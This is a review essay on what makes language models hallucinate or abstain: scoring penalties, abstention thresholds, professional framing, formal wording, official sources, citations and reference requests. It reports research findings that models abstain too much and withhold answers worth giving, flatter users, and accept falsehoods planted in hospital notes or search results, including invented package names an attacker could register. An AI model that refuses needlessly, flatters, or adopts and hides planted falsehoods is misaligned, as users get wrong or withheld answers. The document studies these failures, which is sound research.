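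In the last round, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o followed the threshold loosely and was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even with a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original prompt, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold when the wording is favorable, but not that it usually does.

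### Why the wording can matter more than the penalty

A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still ignore the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose it abstains whenever it is less than 77% sure, whatever the penalty. It will skip the questions it is least sure of, just as Kumaran and colleagues observed. But at a penalty of 1, it will also skip questions where it is 70% sure, giving up an average of 0.4 points on each. At a penalty of 100, it will answer questions where it is 85% sure and lose an average of about 14 points on each.

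Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested separately what happens when the threshold changes and when the prompt names a way to abstain. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of their post-training, and 500 short factual questions. Some prompts used the wording of Kalai and colleagues alone, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

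| Rule stated in the prompt | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| Abstain below 50% (L = 1) | 24% | 93% |
| Abstain below 75% (L = 3) | 20% | 91% |
| Abstain below 90% (L = 9) | 19% | 92% |

The added line greatly raised abstention, even when the prompt stated no rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have raised abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention rates above 90% leave little room to rise, but the threshold also had little effect on four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

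Other changes in wording also affected how often the model abstained. At the 75% threshold, it abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. When the prompt gave no threshold and told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, it abstained 55% of the time. A request to keep the reply to a few words led to a rate of 9%, so the large effect of the "I abstain" line probably doesn't come from its demand for a short reply.

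Moon also showed the models their own earlier answers, stated the chance that each was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Not knowing how likely they were to be right can't fully explain this failure. Some of the models did better when the prompt described the choice in the abstract, without a real question and answer.

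Naming a reply such as "I abstain" makes it an obvious option that the model can choose without any calculation. To respond properly to a penalty, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, work out the threshold and compare the two. This could plausibly explain the difference, though Moon's experiment doesn't establish it.

Earlier studies that Moon reviews are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that models refused more as the penalty grew, though not by the right amount. The models chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. I-CALM (2026) tested prompts that reward abstention and found that the reward had far more effect than the penalty for errors. Kim and Jung (2026) found that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. Ling and colleagues (2026) found that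 adding an "Unknown" option inflated abstention on true-or-false questions.

Models can abstain more without judging better. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, Moon's models answered only 7% of the questions. Moon also applied the threshold from outside, to each model's own assessment of whether its answer was true, after correcting that assessment using known answers. With this method, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, so the line had made them withhold many answers worth giving. The method was less reliable on a new set of questions, where it sometimes did worse than the line.

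Moon's main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest in the study had 32 billion, so these results don't overturn what Kalai and colleagues found in much stronger models. On a similar set of factual questions, none of the four finished models Moon tested abstained detectably more at a threshold of 90% than at 75%.

### Failing to hold back is different from inventing more

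The share of wrong answers mostly didn't rise with the penalty, as it should have if high stakes made models invent more. In the tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, error rates stayed roughly flat on math and medicine and fell on the science questions as some models abstained more. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also became more cautious, though not cautious enough. Models usually failed by taking about the same risks when the penalty was higher. A model that gets 10% of questions wrong loses an average of 0.1 points per question to errors at a penalty of 1, and 10 points at a penalty of 100, without inventing anything extra.

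Two results hint that models may do worse when wrong answers are penalized more. Some of the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested became less accurate at higher penalties, and the models Moon tested abstained slightly less at higher thresholds when the prompt lacked the "I abstain" line. Neither result shows more fabrication, because the medical and science questions were multiple-choice, and even on open factual questions the graders didn't separate invented names from real but mistaken ones.

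These tests also ask for one fact at a time, while the imaginary memo has a dozen blanks. A model would have to apply the rule to each blank separately and return an incomplete document. The administrator also probably wouldn't state a threshold or mention that "not known" is an acceptable entry. When Moon's prompts left out both, the models abstained on only 4% of the questions.

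## Does a professional or formal request raise the rate?

People rarely attach a scoring rule to a request, but they often present it as part of their job. Dasu, Kundu and Tan found that models hallucinated more when an impossible programming request sounded like routine work than when it sounded like a casual question. Earlier research found that models hallucinated less when prompts were more formal. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the programming requests contained a false assumption and the earlier prompts didn't.

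### Requests that nobody can fulfill

Dasu and colleagues wrote their 270 impossible requests by hand, each with a note on why no program could satisfy it. Some refer to a package nobody has published. Others require something a theorem rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory.

These requests also reveal fabrications that ordinary software tests would miss, because any program offered as a solution depends on something false. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code could run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false.

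The 91 solvable requests are lightly edited versions of impossible ones. The 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to them, so the refusals of impossible requests don't come from a general reluctance to write code.

In one impossible request, a user on a deadline wants to load a program's settings from a file with a package called dotenv-vault-lite. No such package exists on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered with an install command, a set of options and a version for the related language TypeScript. The options, which covered the file path, the text encoding and a debugging mode, are those of a popular package called dotenv, so the model was probably describing dotenv under the false name. Of the 17 models, 16 hallucinated on this request. If an attacker had registered the name and put malicious code behind it, anyone who followed the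 instructions would be exposed to that code.

Besides adopting the user's false name, models also added fabrications of their own. MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, but when a user asked about @secure-io/sanitize, another package that doesn't exist, it attributed the package to Microsoft.

### Ten ways of asking

Dasu and colleagues assigned each request to one of ten templates more or less at random. The table gives the share of responses that contained a hallucination, averaged over all 17 models.

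| Framing | Typical wording | Requests | Hallucination rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documentation | "For our internal docs, write a short example" | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Service migration | "We're modernizing a service and need to" | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| Assigned task | "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 31 | 61% | 51–70% |
| Bare command | the task alone | 30 | 58% | 48–68% |
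| Technical lead | "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Deadline | "I'm on a deadline and need to" | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Working in a pair | "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 50% | 38–62% |
| Forum question | "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 21 | 49% | 38–60% |
| Casual question | "Quick question, how do I …?" | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| Learner | "I'm learning [the language] and want to" | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

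The rate for internal documentation was 21 percentage points higher than for the casual and learner framings, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. The rates for requests from a technical lead or with a deadline fell in between. Dasu and colleagues conclude that social pressure matters less than whether a request sounds like something already approved or like an open question.

This is different from an effect of stakes, because none of the templates mentions the consequences of a wrong answer. A deadline makes the work urgent, but it doesn't make an error more harmful. A mistake in a live service would usually do more damage than one in an example for internal documentation, yet the two framings had nearly the same rate.

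The table is also weak evidence that professional settings affect the rate. The four framings that most clearly suggest a workplace (documentation, migration, technical lead and deadline) average about 59%, while the assigned task and the bare command, which mention no workplace, average about 60%. The clearest difference is between telling the model to do something and asking how to do it, since the three framings that ask how average about 45%.

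The idea that approved requests get less scrutiny fits most of this pattern, but a task from a technical lead sounds more thoroughly approved than a bare command, and its rate was slightly lower. Some of the gap may also come from the templates asking for somewhat different things. The documentation framing asks for a written example, while a learner's "Could you show me how?" leaves more room to explain why something can't work.

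### How reliable is the gap?

Each request appeared in only one framing, so comparing framings also means comparing different requests. Models hallucinated on 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages but on only 14% of those with a misspelled real package. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%.

Each framing had only 21 to 32 requests, so one could easily have received more of the deceptive ones. Dasu and colleagues partly corrected for this by subtracting the average rate for each type of request, and the order of the framings stayed the same. But this doesn't correct for differences within a type, such as how plausible an invented package's name sounds.

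The 21-point gap also compares the highest of ten rates with the two lowest. The interval of 8 to 34 points accounts for chance differences in the requests each framing received, but not for choosing the extremes after seeing the results. A rough calculation from the variation between requests suggests that the gap between the highest rate and the two lowest would average about 16 points even if framing had no effect.

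Comparing the three how-to framings with the other seven relies less on the extremes. The rates are 45% and 58% respectively, a gap of 13 points with a margin of error of 7 or 8. This grouping was still chosen after the results were known, but it uses all 270 requests. The difference between questions and instructions is probably real, and probably smaller than 21 points.

All 17 models had downloadable weights, and the strongest closed models were absent. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, so the group average is a poor guide to any one model. The direction of the effect may also differ in stronger models. When Luo and colleagues replaced a request about personal notes with one about an official text, two of their five models complied less often and the others hardly changed. Their official texts had readers who would rely on them, which may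 have prompted more caution than a line about internal documentation.

### Why instructions may get less scrutiny

Several experiments outside programming support the distinction between asking and telling. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that please or agree with the user. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics and turned each into 11 matched versions. One version might ask whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and another might assert that it is. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when asked a question. Their sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for the other versions, and rose further when the user sounded more certain.

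This experiment is better evidence about wording than the programming study because every topic appeared in every version. It also suggests a remedy, since making the models turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling them not to be sycophantic. But the topics had no clear right answers, so the experiment can't measure how often the models invented facts.

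*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), a study of eight models, also found that asking for a judgment made a difference. Of the four changes it tested, asking whether an action was acceptable instead of asking the model to carry it out affected refusals most. A model asked for a judgment has to consider whether the action is a good idea, a step it can skip when told to do the task.

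A model may also miss a falsehood because the user's question is about something else. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, gave an Italian model, Minerva-7B, falsehoods about 25 facts, each in five framings. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 of the 25 facts when the prompt took it for granted and asked about something else, but for only one to four when the prompt stated it and then asked for the truth.

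In 25 cases across the framings, the model repeated the falsehood while its internal activity still contained a trace of the right answer. When Davide and Collovà erased the part of that activity associated with the false answer, the model gave the right one in 11 of the 25, so it had not lost the correct fact in those 11 cases. These results come from one small model, but a request to use dotenv-vault-lite has the same structure, since it assumes that the package exists and asks how to use it.

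People similarly go along with what a speaker takes for granted in conversation, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the idea to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Accommodation is usually sensible. A colleague who asks for help with a package has normally checked that it exists, and a model that questioned every assumption would be tiresome to work with.

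Professional requests often take a decision for granted too. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of dementia care, advises nurses to ask about a measure's ethical considerations instead of saying they plan to introduce it and asking how to proceed. The advice is meant to keep the model from agreeing with a bad plan, but presenting a plan as already decided could also make a model less likely to check a false detail in it.

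If accommodation explains the programming result, rewording should matter much less when a request contains no false assumption. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) gives some support. It measured how often models gave wrong authors for academic papers, and the average rates changed little across three wordings of the prompt. Models did worse on less-cited papers under all three wordings. The wordings may not have differed in formality, so the similar rates show only that some changes in wording have little effect on fabrication.

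### Earlier evidence that formality helps

The best-known study of formal prompts, *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2023), used 2,500 New York Times tweets to prompt 15 models from an earlier generation, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Paid annotators marked made-up people, places, numbers and acronyms in the output. More formal tweets generally led to fewer hallucinations, especially of names and places.

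The researchers measured formality with a formula that Francis Heylighen and Jean-Marc Dewaele published in 1999:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is normally a percentage of the words in the text. A text of only nouns would score 100, and a text of only verbs would score 0. The idea is that formal writing names things explicitly, while informal speech relies on words like "it" and "she" whose meaning depends on the situation. The formula doesn't measure politeness, prestige or whether a text sounds official.

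A high score can therefore reflect how much information a prompt contains. In one example from Rawte and colleagues, the original question is who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party, and the more "formal and concrete" version is which American merchant owned the ship *Dartmouth*. The second version includes a nationality, an occupation and a ship's name, any of which could help the model find the right answer.

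The follow-up paper, *"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting*, has the same problem. Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2024) compare an informal sentence about a "big thing in the corner" with a formal one about a tall wooden cupboard with gold inlays. They acknowledge that formality, readability and concreteness are not independent. They also seem to have scored the informal sentence with raw word counts rather than percentages. It has ten words of the types that the formula adds and one verb, which it subtracts, and (10 − 1 + 100)/2 gives their published score of 54.5. With percentages, it would score about 91, and the supposedly formal sentence would score lower, in the 80s. If they scored the tweets the same way, longer tweets would have tended to count as more formal.

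The 2023 study is also correlational, so it can't show that making a prompt more formal reduces fabrication. The researchers sorted existing tweets into low, middle and high formality, so the groups covered different news events. A formal tweet about a major political event may be easier to elaborate on accurately than a chatty one about an obscure event. Unlike most tests of stakes, the study counted invented details in open-ended writing, but its models are long out of date.

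A much larger study suggests that the information in a query matters more than its professional vocabulary. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) analyzed 369,837 queries from 13 collections of test questions. They had GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of each query. They then sorted the queries into three risk categories by how many of the six answers were scored as hallucinated, using a mostly automatic method. They also had a language model label 17 features of each query, such as whether it was specific and whether it had a clear answer.

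Queries tied to a specialist field had the same overall odds of falling in a higher-risk category for hallucination as other queries (odds ratio 1.00), although the effect varied between collections. Queries that lacked specifics had 2.4 times the odds, while answerable queries had about a third of the odds.

Watson and colleagues warn against treating these associations as causal. Making a question answerable changes what it asks, and almost all the answerable queries differed from the unanswerable ones in other ways. The comparison for specificity is somewhat better because the data contained similar queries with and without specifics. Their measure of hallucination also includes wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, so it counts more than invented details.

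### When clear wording helps and when it doesn't

Formal requests are often clearer because they name the person, place or document involved. When those details are real, they help a model retrieve relevant facts, so it has less to make up. This would explain the result with the New York Times tweets, which were about real events, and it fits the finding about specificity.

Clear wording is less useful when the details are false. The request for dotenv-vault-lite named the package, the registry and the task, and nearly every model still accepted it. A visible spelling mistake would probably have helped more than those specifics did. Instructions and work settings may make the problem worse by giving the impression that somebody has already checked the details.

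Formal language may make a false claim more persuasive. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open models, with up to about 30 billion parameters, on 3,462 false statements, each worded in 19 ways. The most persuasive wordings included formal language, such as "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London", commands to remember the falsehood, and language suited to a small child. Models were less likely to accept a claim presented as the belief of the user's brother or as something that "might" be true. These were single statements from a user, whereas a formal document supplied with the request also brings length, references and a source. The experiment measures whether models adopt a user's false claim. Unlike the study of tweets, it keeps the claim the same while changing the wording.

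This suggests that formality could make some details in the imaginary memo to the appointments committee more accurate and others less accurate. The candidate's full name and university might help the model recall the right dissertation. But if the administrator names the wrong supervisor, a confident official request might make the model less likely to object.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

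A better experiment would put every request in every framing, as Dubois and colleagues did with their debatable questions. Differences between requests would then cancel out. Four versions of the dotenv-vault-lite request might look like this:

| | Question | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Personal project | "For my hobby project, how do I load settings with dotenv-vault-lite?" | "For my hobby project, write code to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite." |
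| Work | "For our internal docs, how do I load settings with dotenv-vault-lite?" | "For our internal docs, write code to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite." |

Researchers could add casual and formal wording, minor and serious consequences for errors, and a matching request for a package that exists. With two options for each of the five features, every request would have 32 versions, so 100 requests would need 3,200 prompts per model, about nine times as many as Dasu and colleagues used. All versions should contain the same facts and ask for the same kind of answer. Each should also come in several paraphrases, since Zhao and colleagues found that rewriting a question can lower accuracy by itself.

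If models accept false assumptions because instructions seem already approved, instructions should increase hallucination about invented packages and make little difference for real ones. If the work setting has its own effect, the hallucination rate should also rise from the top row to the bottom row. If formal wording helps only by adding information, its benefit should disappear once every version contains the same facts. If models respond to stakes, they should object more often, or invent less, in the versions where an error would have serious consequences.

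The experiment also needs requests that name no package and ask the model to recommend one. Researchers could check every recommended name against the registry, which would measure fabrication instead of adoption. They should also count the real names, because a formal request might produce a longer list.

Testing whether a formal request raises the rate requires tasks hard enough to produce some inventions, but not so hard that nearly every answer contains one. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models answered 5,760 questions about facts missing from the text they had received. None of the answers contained an invented fact, so a more casual prompt couldn't have lowered the rate. In tasks involving nonexistent npm packages, the rate is already 94%, which leaves almost no room for a more formal request to raise it.

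## Do official documents and famous sources make models accept more false detail?

In nearly all experiments on official documents and famous sources, researchers write a falsehood, put it in a document such as a hospital note or attach a citation to it, and count how often a model accepts it.

These experiments are still relevant to fabrication because a model that accepts a sentence for sounding like a hospital note might also accept its own official-sounding sentences. Everything the model has written so far is part of the input for its next word, so once it has put an invented supervisor's name in the memo to the appointments committee, it may treat that name like one from an attached letter.

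But a model that copies other people's errors may not invent its own, so adoption can't show whether models make up more in serious settings. Some adoption also comes from trusting a hospital note more than a stranger's post, which is usually a good habit.

### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

In *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026), Omar, Sorin and colleagues measured how often different language models accepted false health claims. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing such claims, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*.

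Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of text that contained the falsehoods: real hospital discharge summaries, each with one made-up recommendation added; common health myths from Reddit; and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. In one altered summary, the added recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary medical guidance.

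Models accepted medical misinformation almost 47% of the time when it was in a hospital note and 9% when it was in a Reddit post, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The rate across all the material was about 32%. Eyal Klang, who co-led the research, concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

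The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the hospital notes and the Reddit posts contained different falsehoods. The Reddit myths were already in circulation, and people often debunk common myths online, so models may have learned from those rebuttals in pretraining. The researchers invented the false advice in the discharge summaries, so nobody had published a rebuttal of it. Each summary also contained only one false item and was otherwise genuine, which may have made the advice easier to miss. These differences probably explain some of the gap between 47% and 9%, but the published figures can't show how much.

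The same experiment contains a fairer test of authority, because each prompt came in a neutral version and ten versions with faulty arguments. Reuters reports that models were more likely to agree with the same false advice when the user claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed it.

### The same falsehood from different people

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 medical cases, a few findings at a time, and asked for a diagnosis. They then told the model that other people favored a particular wrong diagnosis and asked it to reconsider. The wrong diagnosis stayed the same, but the people were experienced clinicians in one version and neighbors with no medical training in the other. The models could abstain both before and after the advice.

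All seven models were less accurate after the clinicians' advice than after the neighbors', by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. GPT-5-mini replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 116 cases after the clinicians' advice and in 15 after the neighbors'. Most of its new wrong answers were the disease the clinicians had suggested. It switched from a correct diagnosis to an abstention less often, in 43 cases after the clinicians' advice.

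The two versions in the main experiment also differed in other wording. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini was right 64.9% of the time with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbors. That gap is about 7 points, compared with about 14 in the main experiment. The source's standing therefore did affect this model, but perhaps half as much as the main comparison suggests.

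In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) also tested falsehoods with no source. They added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. The sentence was a plain statement, a claim by the patient or their family, or an instruction from an official source such as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, for four of the 11 model setups and for the average of all 11.

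| Model | Patient's claim | No source | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 6.0% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 12.1% | 58.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 13.9% | 84.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.3% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| Average of all 11 setups | 18.5% | 65.2% | 69.5% |

On average, an official source was only about 4 points more persuasive than no source, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude it was less persuasive at these settings. Claims attributed to a patient were much less persuasive than all the others. The attribution seems to work as a warning, much as Du and colleagues found when they presented a falsehood as the belief of the user's brother.

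Each of the three framings was tested on different questions, so the questions themselves could have caused the differences. Zhou and colleagues checked this by swapping the framings on a smaller set of questions for three models. Patients' claims were still by far the least persuasive. Official sources were still slightly more persuasive than unattributed statements for Gemini and slightly less persuasive for Claude.

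Following an official source can be reasonable, though. In one of the false sentences, the local sepsis protocol requires a particular antibiotic before a scan. A doctor at that hospital might have good reason to follow the protocol, even if it differs from the textbook. Clinicians who reviewed 89 of the altered questions judged that the original answer clearly remained the best in 84% of them, so a minority of the answers counted as errors may be defensible.

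*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also uses questions from *MedMisBench*, and compares a bare assertion with fabricated evidence. Models were least likely to mention the misleading material that influenced them most, and they mentioned the bare assertion less often than the evidence. This implies that the assertion was more persuasive, even though it offered no support. A user who sees only the final answer may therefore not learn that a misleading sentence changed it.

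### Citations and famous journals

A citation adds a named source without changing the claim. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built AuthorityBench, a test with 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Half of the claims were true and half were false. Each appeared with a real or invented citation, and the researchers also tested the claims without one. They tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and several open models.

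A smaller model, which had the correct labels, judged whether each response was a "hallucination", which in this experiment essentially means endorsing a false claim or rejecting a true one. The test doesn't count details invented by the model being tested.

Adding a citation, whether real or invented, raised all seven models' average error rate across true and false claims. But only the results on false claims show whether a citation makes a model accept more falsehoods, and those results differed by model. An invented citation made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini worse at judging false claims, by up to 4.6 points. It made Llama 3.1 8B, Claude and GPT 5.4 mini better, by almost 14 points for Llama and 6.5 for Claude. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed.

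The three models that made fewer errors on false claims made many more on true ones. With an invented citation, errors on true claims rose by 22 points for Llama, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15 for Claude. These models seem to have become more likely to reject any claim, true or false, which raised their overall error rates. Half of the claims were true, so Claude's 15-point rise on true claims and 6.5-point fall on false ones average out to about 4 more errors per 100 claims.

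Some of that doubt was reasonable, because about half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A medical fact might come with a citation to a law journal, for example. For general knowledge, even the "real" citations were borrowed from the other subjects. Models also did worst on general knowledge, where Claude and Llama misjudged more than three quarters of the true claims that had an invented citation. On legal claims, DeepSeek was wrong 7% of the time when the citation was also legal and 36% when it came from another field, so models apparently respond to whether a source fits the claim.

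Khurana and colleagues write that true claims with invented citations produced the most errors in every model. But in their figures, Gemma 3 4B misjudged 42% of false claims without citations, compared with 24% of true claims with invented ones.

To test whether prestige mattered, they sorted 480 journals and other outlets into four tiers, using published rankings for science, medicine and law. The tier made almost no difference, and an obscure journal influenced the models about as much as *Nature* did. Depending on the model, the highest and lowest error rates across the tiers differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points, and no model's errors rose or fell steadily with prestige.

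This null result is less conclusive than it looks, because the rates for each tier appear to combine true and false claims. Suppose a famous journal made a model 10 points more likely to accept any claim. Errors on false claims would rise by 10 points and errors on true claims would fall by 10, so the combined rate wouldn't change. An unchanged rate could mean that prestige has no effect, or that it makes models more likely to accept both true and false claims. Separate results for false claims would distinguish between these explanations.

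The position of the citation mattered more than the prestige of the source. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and year was the safest for six. The gap between the safest and riskiest formats ranged from 4 to 17 points.

### Research agents and false reports

AI research agents write long reports from documents they find, so they have to decide which sources to believe. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted false documents among the search results for 100 research tasks. Every planted conclusion was false, so greater trust in these documents could only increase the error rate. This design avoids the averaging problem in AuthorityBench.

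For each task, a model wrote several versions of the same false conclusion, varying the publisher's authority (high, medium or low) and the format (paper, news story, blog or social media post). One false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new feature that improved accuracy by at least 17.3% and that 92% of research groups had adopted it. The researchers tested two open agent systems, each running on three models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. They counted a report as wrong only if it stated the false conclusion as its own.

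| False document | Average of six open setups | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high-authority publisher | 53.0% | 41% |
| News story, high-authority publisher | 44.0% | 34% |
| Post, high-authority publisher | 37.5% | 28% |

The publisher's authority mattered here, but mainly when it dropped from medium to low. In the chemistry example, the high-authority publishers included an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center", the medium ones a regional research center, and the low ones a forum for enthusiasts. Moving from high to medium, which comes closest to changing only the institution's eminence, lowered adoption by 3 points in the open setups and 8 points in Gemini. Moving from medium to low lowered it by 12 and 38 points. Adoption depended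 mostly on whether the publisher was an institution or something like a forum, and much less on how eminent the institution was.

The open setups were more likely to accept information from a paper by a low-authority publisher than from a post by a high-authority one, while Gemini was much more likely to accept it from the post. A paper-like format can therefore make up for a low-authority publisher in some systems but not in others.

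Format also combines several cues. The papers were longer and denser than the posts, as were the formal documents compared with the casual ones in the study by Luo and colleagues. The open agents also had to find a document before they could accept its claims, so papers may have been more effective partly because searches returned them more often. Search can't fully explain the result, though, because the four formats came out in the same order with Gemini, which received the documents directly. In the chemistry example, all four versions mention a review in *Nature Catalysis*, so even the post, the most casual version, gains some prestige from the journal.

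The agents adopted these conclusions even though the falsehoods were detectable. Before the experiment, five models with web search had checked every document and classified it as misleading. Three of those models also ran the open agents, where they often accepted the same falsehoods when their task was to write a report. A general instruction to verify important claims lowered adoption in one of the open systems from 60–76% to 37–57%. In *MedMisBench*, a warning that the added context might be false lowered the error rate by 10 to 14 points. Instructions can therefore make models more careful, but many errors remain even after an explicit warning.

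### The kind of source matters more than its rank

Models give much more weight to clinicians, institutions and papers than to patients, neighbors and forums. Differences in rank among respectable sources have small effects or none that the experiments could detect. Adding a citation makes some models more likely to accept false claims and others less likely.

In *MedMisBench*, unattributed statements were nearly as persuasive as official protocols, which suggests that an official label adds little trust. Models may accept most statements unless the attribution signals doubt, as "the patient believes" does. Hospital notes would then be dangerous mainly because they contain few such signals.

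This matters for fabrication because a model's own sentences are usually plain, unattributed statements too. If prestige made models more likely to accept a claim, an invented detail in a document for a supreme court might mislead them more than the same detail in a casual reply. If models accept plain statements by default, it could mislead them equally in both, and the formal document would be riskier mainly because it contains more details to get wrong. These experiments can't show which is true, because the researchers supplied the falsehood every time.

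## Do requests for references and rigorous reports produce invented ones?

A request for references is an unusually clear demand for specifics, because a model with no search tool has to write every title, author, journal and year from memory. The prompt doesn't normally contain a falsehood, so an invented reference is the model's own fabrication. Invented references are also easier to count than invented doses or dates, because researchers can look references up in databases.

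### What happens when nobody asks for references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web search for papers on 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. The models gave 69,557 references, which Naser looked up in three databases. The share classified as hallucinated ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Naser also asked for explanations rather than papers on the same topics, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. Naser concludes that models invent references because people ask for them.

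The comparison doesn't establish this, because the control prompts told the models not to cite papers or authors. The zero shows that all ten models followed that instruction. A prompt that said nothing about references would have better tested whether models add them on their own.

Even without the ban, the count might have missed some citations. Naser's software counted a citation only if it had at least two of three features: a recognizable author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) or volume and page numbers. It would have missed a sentence about "a 2019 trial at Stanford". Naser also didn't check the explanations for invented numbers, methods or findings, so they may have contained many of those.

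Models sometimes add references that nobody requested. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described one case to a Chinese reporter, 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and checked the citations, but a journal editor questioned one of them. The chatbot had added a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

The prompts that did ask for papers told the model both "Only cite papers you are confident exist" and "List at least 8 papers." A model that could recall only three had to break one of these instructions. The administrator's request for a reference for every entry in the imaginary memo creates the same conflict.

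### What the percentages cover

Naser's rates for individual models combine two tasks. In one, models listed papers from memory. In the other, they picked five papers from a supplied list of real ones, which gave them little reason to invent anything.

Naser reports a hallucination rate of 74.1% for requests for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work, but an overall rate of 41.7%. The two higher figures therefore can't cover all the references. They almost certainly cover only those that models listed from memory, though Naser doesn't say so.

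Mixing the tasks also makes the ranking of models unreliable. The totals imply that each model received 606 requests of each kind. A model that gave eight papers from memory and picked five from the list each time would produce 7,878 references. Eight of the ten models averaged 7,839, but GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555, not many more than the 3,030 it would have given by picking from the lists alone. Its rate of 11.4% may so be a poor measure of how often it invents papers from memory.

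The rates also depend heavily on how closely a reference had to match a real one. Naser scored each match from 0 to 100 and classified anything below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of these references scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it found that 71 were real. With a cutoff of 65, the rates for individual models fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the references originally classified as hallucinated bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed paper.

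Many of the others looked like garbled versions of real titles. Some are probably ordinary mistakes in citing a real paper, while others may be new titles assembled from familiar phrases. A similarity score isn't always enough to tell them apart.

### Recent papers and famous papers

The gap between recent and seminal work is better evidence than the ranking, because both kinds of request asked for the same details about each paper. All ten models did worse on recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points, probably because famous older papers appear many times in their training data and recent ones appear less often or not at all.

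The result also shows that a request for prestigious sources is not always a difficult one. The prompt for seminal work, defined as the "most important and influential" papers, sounds at least as demanding as the prompt for recent advances from 2020 to 2025, but it produced fewer hallucinated references. Asking for prestigious sources may reduce fabrication if the model has memorized those sources best.

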